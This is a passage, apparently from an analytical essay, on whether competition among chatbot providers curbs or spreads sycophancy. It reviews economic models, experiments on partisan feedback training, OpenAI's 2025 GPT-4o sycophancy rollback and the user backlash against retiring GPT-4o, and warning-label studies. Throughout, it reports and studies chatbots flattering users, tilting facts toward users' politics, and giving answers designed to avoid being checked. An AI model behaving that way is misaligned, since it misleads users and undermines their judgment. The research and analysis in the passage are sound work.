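Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume users make the best possible use of each chatbot and draw the right conclusions from what it tells them. Neither part of this assumption holds for users who count only the answers that agree with them.

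The model's providers also differ from real ones. They care about what users do, but not about whose chatbot users consult, whereas real providers need customers. That need would give providers another reason to be honest if customers chose chatbots by results, but another reason to agree with users if customers chose chatbots that agreed with them.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average over all the questions a user asks. The user's benefit runs from 0 to 1, so if one question in fifty is contested, a chatbot that is useless on those lowers the average benefit by at most 0.02. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 would allow that. The guarantee is more informative about contested questions if people choose a separate chatbot for them.

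### Many users and personalized chatbots

The example has only one voter, but real providers serve people whose interests conflict. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users and compares personalized chatbots with anonymous ones, which follow the same policy for everyone.

Under two assumptions, every user of personalized chatbots does nearly as well in equilibrium as they would with a perfectly aligned chatbot that had the information all the providers share. The first is that each provider's interests divide into separate parts, one for each user. The second is that each user's interests are roughly a weighted sum of the parts that concern them, with no negative weights. Personalization lets a provider win over a badly served user without changing what it tells anyone else.

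Anonymous chatbots can fail under the same condition. Suppose a tenant and a landlord both need to understand a new rent law. Provider A gains 1 if the tenant understands it and 3 if the landlord gives up, while provider B gains 1 if the landlord understands it and 3 if the tenant gives up. If both chatbots stay vague, both users give up and each provider gets 3. If either chatbot explains the law, both users read the explanation and each provider gets only 1, so both chatbots stay vague.

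With personalized chatbots, A can explain the law to the tenant and B can explain it to the landlord. This competition helps the users, but each provider gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3. Neither provider can do better by going back to vague answers.

In an anonymous market, new users can also leave existing users worse off, because a provider that used to explain everything may become vague to keep the newcomers uninformed. With personalized chatbots, the guarantee for existing users still holds.

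Personalization therefore helps users in this model, but in the newspaper model it would remove the diversity that protects careful readers. The results differ because users reward different things in the two models. A provider that knows its users well can offer them better decisions or more pleasing stories, and will offer whichever attracts them.

Collina and colleagues tested the conditions for their many-user model on Pew survey questions from 2017 and 2021, on topics such as gender, health, the economy and democracy. Demographic groups stood in for users, and language models stood in for providers. Weighted mixes of the models' answers, with no negative weights, matched the groups' answers well. The match improved as they added models, although some groups were harder to match. They also tested a stricter condition that can protect users of anonymous chatbots, under which each provider's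 interests must be a mix of users' interests. Errors were about 40% larger for this condition than for the first.

The test defines a user's benefit from an answer as the share of their demographic group that would choose it, so the best answer for a conservative is the one most popular among conservatives. By this definition, a perfectly aligned chatbot agrees with the user's group. On contested questions, the outcome the optimistic theorem predicts is therefore much the same as the one feared by people who worry about shopping for agreement. The survey results can't show whether competition would give users better judgment or only more agreement.

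### An adviser who also wants the user to be happy

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI that has more information than the user about some fact that matters to the user. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user believes they are, so it biases its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

Sophisticated users expect a chatbot's answers to tilt toward their views and correct for this, but they still learn less than they would from an honest chatbot, because the tilted answers depend less on the facts. Suppose rent caps reduce new building by 0%, 10% or 20%, each equally likely. A chatbot trying to please a tenant says "little effect" if the true figure is 0% or 10%, while one trying to please a landlord says "large effect" if it is 10% or 20%.

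If the truth is 10%, a sophisticated tenant who hears "little effect" estimates 5%, and a sophisticated landlord who hears "large effect" estimates 15%. Each user's estimates are right on average over the three possibilities, but neither user can tell which possibility is true. Naive users take the advice literally, so the tenant believes 0% and the landlord 20%. This invented example shows how political preferences can divide people on a question of fact. Egorov and Sonin find that such accommodation polarizes and radicalizes users who underestimate it.

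Conlon and Schwardmann turn their own explanation, that users adjust for the support they expect, into a simpler model with more reassuring conclusions. Let $t$ be the AI's actual shift towards each user's side and $\hat{t}$ the shift that users expect. If two users start a distance $g$ apart and give the advice a weight $w$, advice changes the distance between them on average by

$$w\,[\,2(t - \hat{t}) - g\,].$$

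Advice drives people further apart only if they underestimate the shift by more than half the initial distance between their views, so people who disagree strongly could be quite naive and still move closer together. If they anticipate the shift correctly, sycophancy does no harm in this model because, unlike in Egorov and Sonin's model, it doesn't make the answers less informative.

Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed people receive less slanted and more informative advice. The distortion matters most when a person's factual beliefs count against their political preferences, as when a tenant wants rent caps but suspects that they reduce construction. If the tenant already believed that caps were harmless, the adviser would have less reason to distort the facts. This differs from the usual fear about echo chambers, which is that agreement does the most damage among people whose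 beliefs already fit their politics.

The model has only one adviser, so any conclusion about competition is an inference. Naive users would probably move to the adviser who tilts most in their favor, because they mistake the tilt for good news. Sophisticated users have a reason to pay for accuracy. Competition could then produce both accurate and tilted advisers, and those who tilt most would serve the users least able to correct for it.

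### A reason to agree when agreement earns nothing

Chatbots could become sycophantic even if users wanted only accuracy. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model a company that advertises its chatbot's skill in an area such as advanced mathematics, and a user who has a question about something else, such as tax. The user doesn't know whether the chatbot is as reliable on tax as it is advertised to be on mathematics. The company wants the user to think so, because users leave once they conclude otherwise. The company gets no direct reward for agreement.

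A weak chatbot that gives estimates on a scale has to exaggerate to look reliable. A reliable chatbot has strong evidence, so its estimate can be far from what the user expected, while a weak one should stay closer to that expectation. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, where a source names one of two possibilities instead, sources look reliable by agreeing with users.

In Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example, a chatbot as good as advertised would move its answer 97% of the way from the user's expectation to the figure its evidence suggests. The actual chatbot is weaker and should move only 30% of the way. If a user expects a tax bill of $1,000 and the evidence suggests $2,000, the weaker chatbot's honest answer is $1,300. The table shows which answer makes it look most reliable, depending on how often users check.

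| Share of answers users check | Most profitable answer |
|---|---|
| None | About $1,540 |
| A quarter, at random | About $1,360 |
| All | About $1,320 |

More checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it.

Most people, though, tend to accept an answer they expected and check one that surprises them, rather than checking at random. Checks hurt a weak chatbot, because its answers are usually further from the truth than those of the chatbot in the advertisement. The company therefore gains by keeping answers close to what users already think, because users are then less likely to check. In another version of the example, users never check an answer that matches their expectation exactly, and the chance of a check rises to a quarter for very surprising answers. The company's best policy is then to shift about 85% of answers towards the user's view and exaggerate the rest.

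Shopping among chatbots can create this incentive. A tenant who turns to Gemini only when ChatGPT surprises them may sincerely want a second opinion, but the habit gives OpenAI a reason not to surprise them, because surprising answers get checked more often. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, a check reveals the truth, whereas Gemini provides only another opinion, but they argue that a less reliable check would also leave the company with a reason to avoid scrutiny.

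The model predicts that sycophancy varies by topic. It declines where the chatbot is nearly as reliable as advertised, because checking its answers then reveals little. It also declines where the chatbot has almost no information, because honest answers would all stay close to the user's expectation and reveal how little information it has. More impressive advertising makes sycophancy more common, since users then judge each mistake against a higher standard.

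Cheng and Reshidi conclude that a provider could stop rewarding agreement in training and still have a reason to produce sycophantic answers. They don't show that any provider deliberately produces such answers. A provider could also do so unintentionally if users caught more of the mistakes in surprising answers and therefore gave those answers more bad ratings.

### Which assumptions fit which questions

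The models differ mainly in their assumptions about whether users want to be right or to have their views confirmed, whether they discount flattery, and whether they can check answers. All three vary with the question the user asks.

| Question | Can the user find out who was right? | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| How much notice must a landlord give? | Yes, quickly | Collina and colleagues |
| Do rent caps reduce building? | Partly, with effort | Cheng and Reshidi, or Egorov and Sonin |
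| Should the city cap rents? | No, where the answer depends on values | Mullainathan and Shleifer |
| Do I owe my brother an apology? | Partly, from what happens next | Egorov and Sonin |

Competition is most likely to reward accuracy on questions like the one about a landlord's notice, where the user wants the right answer, can look up the law, and suffers if the answer is wrong. Someone who asks many such questions can learn which chatbot is most reliable, much as the optimistic model requires.

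The effect of rent caps on building is harder to check because the tenant would have to read studies. The tenant has little reason to do that when the answer is welcome, so Cheng and Reshidi's assumption about selective checking is realistic here. The tenant may also have a preferred answer, as in Egorov and Sonin's model. How much harm this does depends on whether people discount flattery, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they do. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants moved closer together in their views after talking to an ordinary chatbot, as they would if they discounted its support. But Rathje and colleagues' participants thought that chatbots that validated their views were unbiased, which suggests that they discounted the validation very little.

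No factual check can settle whether a city should cap rents. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model fits such questions best because its readers like to have their beliefs confirmed but also dislike slant. How far competition pushes answers towards users' views depends on the relative strength of these two preferences. Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for extra sycophancy, and people in both parties rated unslanted political answers highest, so the taste for confirmation may be fairly weak. If so, providers could also attract users with balanced answers.

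Cheng and Reshidi mention a study by Ranaldi and Pucci in which models were more sycophantic on questions of opinion than on questions with an objective answer. Cheng and Reshidi's own mechanism can't easily explain this, because a pure question of values has no truth for a check to reveal. Training that directly rewards agreement is a more likely cause.

When users ask personal moral questions, both their comfort and the quality of the advice are at stake. They may see some evidence of that quality later, for example when a brother they quarreled with stops answering calls. But a person who followed flattering advice may blame the brother and keep trusting the chatbot. Most people also have too few serious quarrels to compare chatbots by how well their advice turns out, so a provider has little to gain from being right on these questions.

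## How politically divided audiences could pull models apart

In the economists' models, a provider shifts its answers towards users' views because it expects to gain. Chatbots could also drift apart without any provider wanting them to. When a conservative landlord leaves ChatGPT for Grok, the landlord's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings go to xAI instead of OpenAI. If xAI trains Grok on those ratings, Grok becomes slightly more conservative and attracts more conservatives, while ChatGPT has lost a user who would have pulled it to the right.

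Törnberg and colleagues proposed this feedback loop in September 2026 and called it the "centrifugal alignment spiral". It occurs only if people with different politics choose different chatbots, each model learns from its own users, and the resulting differences affect which chatbot people choose next. Their evidence for the first condition is the choice experiment in which Republicans favored Grok and Democrats favored Claude. They tested the second by retraining models, then simulated what would happen if all three conditions held.

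The loop doesn't depend on why users first divide among chatbots, so a boycott or an employer's choice of chatbot could also start it.

### Training two copies of the same model

Törnberg and colleagues made two copies each of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, three open models that anyone can download and retrain. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. They trained one copy of each model on feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on feedback from a 90% Republican one.

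The users who gave the feedback were synthetic. For each of 500 questions from Pew surveys, the untrained model wrote eight answers, each choosing one of the survey's options. A synthetic Democrat preferred the answer most popular among real Democrats and rejected the least popular one. Synthetic Republicans did the same with Republican opinion. Each question had 50 such users. Training then made the model more likely to give the preferred answers and less likely to give the rejected ones.

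The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely, without saying anything about the user. They repeated the process five times for each model. On average, the two Qwen copies chose different answers from each other on 40.9% of the questions, the two GPT-OSS copies on 20.6%, and the two Mistral copies on 12.1%.

Some of those differences could be accidents of training. But in all five runs of all three models, the copy trained by Democrats gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. If the direction of the difference were random, the chance of that result in all five runs of any one model would be 1 in 32.

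With gentler training, the two copies disagreed much less often, on 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

### Topics left out of training

A model that has learned Democratic answers on welfare might simply reuse them on similar welfare questions. To rule this out, Törnberg and colleagues removed one of four broad areas, such as foreign policy or economic policy, from training and tested the copies only on that area.

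The Qwen copies still disagreed on 34–40% of questions, depending on prompt wording, and they differed in the expected political direction in every run. Mistral showed a stable political difference mainly on economics and welfare. The GPT-OSS copies also gave different answers, but the direction varied with the topic and the prompt. These tests were fairly small, with only eight usable questions on foreign policy.

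Other experiments make this kind of transfer more believable. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The answers were factually defensible and mentioned no parties or politicians. The model still shifted in the same political direction as its training answers on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and even on some everyday preferences.

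One possible explanation is that some parts of a model shape its stance on many political topics. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) identified "general political neurons", which affect a model's stance on several topics, and other neurons that affect only one. Inhibiting just 5% of neurons during training limited the spread from one topic to others. A provider could try something similar to learn from users' ratings on one subject without changing its model's politics elsewhere.

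### Pooling the feedback

If each model drifts because it gets feedback only from its own users, mixing the feedback should stop the drift. Törnberg and colleagues tested this on a smaller Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They gradually replaced each copy's audience with users drawn from the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
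|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

At 100%, both copies learned from the same population but from separately drawn users, so the remaining 3.8% roughly measures how much two copies differ by chance. This suggests that chance explains little of the 31.9%, although each condition was run only once.

More feedback from a divided audience made the two copies disagree more often. They disagreed on 20.6% of new questions with 10 synthetic users per question, and on 32.9% with 50. The added users were no more extreme and answered the same questions, so repetition alone caused the increase.

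Pooling users' ratings is easy within one company but hard between competitors. OpenAI can combine the ratings of all ChatGPT users, but if most of them lean left, the combined ratings will too. It could give conservative users' ratings more weight if it knew which users were conservative. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that companies could instead share reference data or testing standards, but acknowledge that firms have commercial reasons not to. Someone would also have to decide whose opinions count in the shared pool and how much weight to give a minority's views.

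### Learning to answer by party

In the toy formula $a = s + k\hat{u}$, feedback from a one-sided audience changes the slant $s$. If a model has users from both parties and can infer which party a user supports, training can instead increase the sycophancy $k$, so that each side gets answers it likes.

Törnberg and colleagues trained each model on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, stating the user's party each time. They then asked each model new questions as a Democrat and as a Republican. Mistral's answers differed by party on about 19–24% of questions, and Qwen's on only 3–4%. GPT-OSS's results depended on the prompt format.

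When copies of each model had separate audiences, Mistral's diverged least and Qwen's diverged most. This hints that a model could tailor its answers to each user instead of drifting apart, but the evidence is weak because each model had only one training run. If the hint is right, a single chatbot could keep customers from both parties while telling them different things. Tailoring may be weaker in deployed chatbots when users don't state their party. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT's memory tilted its answers only slightly.

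### A simulated market

The training experiments cover one round of feedback. To study many rounds, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four chatbots, each with a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Half the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4, and their views never change. The chatbots start near 0, with small random differences.

In each round, a user at position $x$ gives a chatbot at position $z$ the score

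$$U = -\alpha\,|x - z| + \rho,$$

where $\alpha$ is how much users care about political fit. The loyalty bonus $\rho$ applies only to the chatbot the user chose last time, and the main simulations set it to zero. The probability of choosing a chatbot is its $e^{U}$ divided by the sum of $e^{U}$ over all the chatbots. With $\alpha = 4$ and just two chatbots, at −0.05 and 0.05, a user at 0.4 chooses the nearer one about 60% of the time.

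Each chatbot then moves towards the average feedback from its users, $f$:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \eta\,(f - z) - \lambda z.$$

Here $\eta$ is how strongly the model responds to feedback, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the provider's other efforts to keep the model neutral pull it back to the center.

Suppose nine in ten of a chatbot's users are at 0.4 and the rest at −0.4. Their average is $0.9 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.32$. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, a chatbot at 0 moves to $0.05 \times 0.32 = 0.016$ in one step. Later steps are smaller, because the chatbot is closer to its users and the pull to the center is stronger. If the audience stays the same, the chatbot stops where the two forces balance:

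$$z = \frac{\eta}{\eta + \lambda}\,f = \frac{0.05}{0.06} \times 0.32 \approx 0.27.$$

It gets halfway there in about 11 steps.

In the full simulation, the audience changed as the chatbots' positions shifted. Small initial differences grew, and the chatbots almost always kept their order, so one that began slightly to the right of the others usually ended well to the right. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among users before passing it to the chatbots, users sorted themselves as before, but the chatbots barely separated. Giving every chatbot the same pooled feedback limited the separation about as well.

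### When small differences grow

Divided audiences push chatbots further apart only if they can keep them further from the center than they already are. Suppose two chatbots are on opposite sides of the center and, for simplicity, every user is at −0.4 or 0.4. If the parties' choices of chatbot differ by a share $g$, the average user of the right-hand chatbot is at $0.4g$. With the same $\eta$ and $\lambda$, that audience can keep the chatbot at five-sixths of $0.4g$.

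The choice experiment found gaps of 10.3 and 19.9 percentage points. It couldn't show how far apart the chatbots seemed to users, so Törnberg and colleagues considered distances from the center of 0.05 and 0.10. Those assumptions decide the outcome:

| Gap between the parties' choices | Chatbots' current distance from the center | Distance the audience can sustain | Differences between chatbots |
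|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 0.05 | 0.034 | Shrink |
| 10.3 points | 0.10 | 0.034 | Shrink |
| 19.9 points | 0.05 | 0.066 | Grow |
| 19.9 points | 0.10 | 0.066 | Shrink |

Differences grow when $\alpha = 4$, the value used in the main simulations. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that this is near the top of the plausible range, and in their full simulation, differences grow in some plausible cases and not in others. They don't predict that the market will split.

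Loyalty makes growth more likely because users who drift to a chatbot they find agreeable stay there. With a loyalty bonus of 1.99, the value implied by the experiment's 71% rate of repeat choices, growth would occur in two more of the four cases. This bonus may overstate the effect of loyalty, since not all of the repeat choices were habit.

Strengthening the pull to the center, $\lambda$, from 0.01 to 0.05 reduces the sustainable distance in the growing case from 0.066 to 0.040, and the differences shrink instead of growing. Gentler training also slows the growth. Törnberg and colleagues estimate that it corresponds to an $\eta$ of about 0.018, at which the differences in the growing case would only just grow.

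Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) reached a stronger conclusion in an older theoretical paper, *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, about services that keep retraining on whoever uses them. They proved that in every outcome that recovers from small disturbances, each group of users ends up with a single service. In their model, users keep moving towards whichever service suits them better, and nothing pulls the services back to a shared center. By contrast, users in the simulation sometimes choose the chatbot that suits them less, no matter how long the simulation runs.

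Dean and colleagues also found that users tend to be better served when there are several services. That is good for music recommendations, but on a contested question, being "better served" could just mean hearing more of what one already thinks. A provider that measured satisfaction might therefore see the split as an improvement.

### Real users and larger models

The synthetic users were much more partisan than real ones because each gave the most popular answer in their party. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans say yes to a policy. In a real audience that is 90% Democratic, 67% would say yes, compared with 43% in one that is 90% Republican, a gap of 24 points. With synthetic users, every Democrat would say yes and every Republican would say no, so the shares would be 90% and 10%, a gap of 80 points.

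Feedback from real people has produced smaller effects. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany of answers on gender-related topics. Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored about five percentage points higher on that quality than models trained on conservatives' ratings, but the toxicity of their answers did not differ significantly. Ratings of agreement with a political position might differ more between liberals and conservatives, but the study's raters weren't judging that.

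The 90/10 audience is also far from today's market. The choice experiment implies that only 55–60% of people pick their own side's chatbot when there are two. A 90/10 split may be realistic for a product like Gab's Arya, but for other chatbots it is closer to where the loop could end than to where it would start. In the simplified market with $\alpha = 4$, about 89% of each chatbot's users eventually come from one side.

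Model size is a weaker objection. The models that Törnberg and colleagues trained are small by current standards, but in Graham and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1, a much larger commercial model, shifted more than Gemma-3 12B, a small open one. However, Graham and colleagues trained the models to imitate written answers instead of learning from ratings. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved the leftward shift and removed most of the rightward one. Real training uses far more unrelated data, which should dilute political feedback further.

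Most real feedback isn't about politics, but it might still affect a model's political answers. Graham and colleagues shifted models' political answers by training them on answers about music, with country on one side and pop, indie and hip-hop on the other. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), training a model to support certain sports teams made its political answers less certain and sometimes changed them.

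The largest gap in the argument is whether users would respond to the differences that feedback creates. Törnberg and colleagues propose a blind choice between the two trained copies, but nobody has run that test yet. Someone who compared the Mistral copies on highly divisive questions would get the same answer from both about seven times in eight, and might never notice that they differ.

Blind comparisons of ordinary models suggest that politics affects which models people prefer, but not very much. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK chat with two unnamed models at once, on any topic they liked, and pick the better one. Among 28 models, a model's rank within a political group differed from its overall rank by an average of 1.5 places. For age groups, the average difference was 2.8 places. If chatbots do adapt to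 their audiences, they could end up divided more by age than by party.

### What providers do with feedback

Providers publish little about how they use ratings, but OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account after an April 2025 update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the simulation, this corresponds to raising $\eta$ and lowering $\lambda$.

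The episode shows that ratings can change a deployed chatbot and that a provider can reverse the change quickly once it notices. OpenAI also tests new versions on a small number of users, and it released this one partly because those users liked it. An audience can therefore affect which model a company releases even if the company never trains on that audience's ratings. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention political slant or say how much weight it gives ratings.

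A gradual political drift would be harder to spot than sudden flattery. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models mentioned goblins and other creatures more and more often, starting with GPT-5.1. The habit grew over several generations before the company traced the cause. A large drift would also take time to develop. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so if each counted as one step in the simulation, 11 steps would take more than two years. However, the simulation's steps don't correspond to any fixed period, and real updates vary in size.

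Deployed chatbots show no clear sign of this feedback loop so far. Brookings found in autumn 2025 that chatbots other than Grok hadn't changed much as politics in Washington shifted. Grok's provider had deliberately rewritten its instructions, which is a simpler explanation for Grok's change than feedback from its users. Conlon and Schwardmann found no rise in sycophancy since 2024, although one might expect a rise if ratings were driving most updates.

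The campaign to quit ChatGPT may offer a test, because it brought Claude many new users at once. If the newcomers were mostly left-leaning and Anthropic trains on their ratings, later versions of Claude should have moved left compared with models whose audiences stayed the same. Researchers would need to know the newcomers' politics, and Anthropic would have to disclose what else it changed.

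## Whether fixing one model helps when users can leave it

A provider can retrain its own chatbot if it finds it too agreeable, but it can't retrain its competitors' chatbots. Suppose four chatbots each agree with a user half the time, independently of one another. One provider then retrains its chatbot to agree only 10% of the time. For someone who asks only that chatbot, the chance of agreement falls from 50% to 10%. For a shopper who keeps asking until one of the four agrees, the chance falls only from 94% ($1 - 0.5^4$) to 89% ($1 - 0.9 \times 0.5^3$).

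The value of the fix therefore depends on how many of the chatbot's users shop. If a share $\sigma$ of them do, average agreement falls by this many percentage points:

$$40(1-\sigma) + 5\sigma = 40 - 35\sigma.$$

| Share of users who shop | Average agreement before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 54% | 18% |
| 14% | 56% | 21% |
| 43% | 69% | 44% |
| 80% | 85% | 73% |

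The 14% and 43% are Apptopia's and Zou's estimates of the share of US chatbot users who regularly use more than one. Most of these people probably don't ask more than one chatbot the same contested question, so the true share of shoppers is likely near the top of the table, where the fix keeps most of its value.

Fixing one model could also lead more users to shop around. If 10% of users shopped before the fix, 56% would have to shop afterwards to bring average agreement back to 54%. That seems unlikely, but switching permanently undoes more of the fix than comparing chatbots does, because someone who moves to one of the other three chatbots and asks only that one is back at 50% agreement on every subject.

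After the fix, competitors would get more visits even if nobody's habits changed. A shopper who starts with the fixed chatbot now looks elsewhere nine times in ten, up from five in ten. More switching therefore doesn't prove that the fix has failed.

Some users are right, although the example treats all agreement as a problem. A model that agreed with only 10% of users would be contrary rather than honest. A good fix removes only the agreement that depends on who is asking.

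### April 2025: a fix that users asked for

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the best-known attempt to make one model less sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the decisions behind it, based on the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tried several candidate versions on some of its users, who preferred the answers of one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people, but the company released it anyway.

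Unlike the testers, users complained at once about absurd flattery, and one got ChatGPT to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday. The company admitted that its launch checks had not included a test for sycophancy and promised to add one. It also promised to hold back future models over behavior problems, even when user data looked good.

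This episode is a poor test of whether users undermine a fix by leaving. The loudest users wanted the fix, and those who liked HH had it for only a few days. The rollback also removed only part of the sycophancy. It restored a version from March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

### August 2025: a fix that users resisted

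The release of GPT-5 is a better test because OpenAI took away something many users wanted to keep. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating than GPT-4o and more likely to push back against delusional thinking. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

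Few of the protesters talked about going to a competitor. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One of the few users who mentioned switching wrote, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini". Lai explains why such posts were rare using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (complaining). On this account, people who saw GPT-4o as a particular companion couldn't get it from Google, so they put pressure on OpenAI instead.

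A larger study, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), had a similar result. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Only 2.3% of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives, and that category included ways of reaching GPT-4o itself through OpenAI's developer interface. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% argued that nothing else was equivalent.

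Neither study can show how many users left. Both used posts with a hashtag for keeping GPT-4o, so they would have missed anyone who moved to Claude without protesting. The posts also came from a small, committed group. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's data posted about ten times each.

The fix weakened mainly because of OpenAI's own response. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and an attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. By then, customers could choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2,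 which offered more warmth and more control over tone.

Competition can pressure a provider to weaken a fix even if few users leave, because the provider fears that they will. But a warmer chatbot isn't necessarily more sycophantic. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a memory profile didn't significantly increase GPT-5.1's agreement with users, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in sycophancy across providers. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts, not validation, made people more extreme. OpenAI may have been able to restore much of the tone people missed without restoring as much of the harm.

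OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the demand, because people on free plans had not regained access to the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another user backlash, partly over the newer model's colder personality, and Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement. OpenAI didn't reverse its decision this time, but it had needed six more months and a more pleasant replacement to complete the removal it first planned for August.

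Users in the GPT-4o case were defending a companion or a working method, and few competitors could offer a close substitute for either. An opinion is much easier to replace. A tenant who wants to hear that rent control works needs only one paragraph that agrees, and Grok or Gemini may supply it just as well as ChatGPT. Users might therefore undermine a fix more often on contested questions than those users did.

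### Warning users instead of changing the model

A provider could also leave its model unchanged and warn people about it. Legislators have proposed warning labels for chatbots, especially to protect minors. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people. As in Cheng and colleagues' live chat, each participant discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to take their side.

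The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first saw no label. The second saw a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth saw the same warning plus a statement that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The banner stayed on screen throughout the conversation.

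The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The table compares the two fuller warnings with no label, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
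| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change what people think of a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influences them. This is convincing for people's willingness to make amends, at least with the fuller warning, because the results rule out an improvement of more than about 0.1. The evidence is weaker for people's belief that they were in the right. The estimated reductions of 0.08 and 0.09 are almost as large as the significant drop in perceived objectivity, and the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 0.2. Labels may help a little, but they are not a reliable safeguard.

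Warnings about political bias seemed to work better in the experiment described earlier, where they made a chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. This may be because they made people see the chatbot as favoring the other side, which gave them a reason to resist it. Few people want to resist a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel. The topic alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings about sycophancy also failed to reduce overconfidence in political discussions.

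The fall in willingness to return matters when users have a choice. If only one provider displays a warning, some of its users may switch to a competitor whose chatbot flatters them just as much but has no warning. The provider would then lose those customers without protecting them from flattery.

### Removing sycophancy but leaving slant

A fix that removes only sycophancy can give users a new reason to shop. In the toy formula $a = s + ku$, a chatbot's answer $a$ is its slant $s$ plus its sycophancy $k$ times the user's view $u$. The tenant, whose view was 0.8, got 0.46 from a chatbot with a slant of −0.1 and a sycophancy of 0.7, and 0.4 from one with a slant of 0.4 and no sycophancy. These answers were so close that the tenant had no reason to leave the first chatbot for the second. Removing the first chatbot's sycophancy would lower its answer to −0.1, and the tenant would then get more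 agreement from the second.

Suppose the first provider cuts its sycophancy, $k$, to zero. The tenant's answer falls to −0.1, which makes the competitor's much more attractive. The landlord, whose own view is at −0.8, also gets −0.1 instead of −0.66. Both now have a reason to look for a chatbot that leans their way. If every provider removed sycophancy but kept its slant, users who want agreement could find it only by choosing the right company, which would begin to sort users politically.

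An even-handed answer may avoid this. A chatbot could tell the tenant that rent caps do slightly more harm than good, or it could give the best arguments for and against them. Both answers might score close to zero on the scale, but only the second includes the arguments the tenant hoped to find. A provider that removes sycophancy is likely to lose fewer users if it also gives both sides, given Garrett's results and the high ratings both parties gave unslanted answers.

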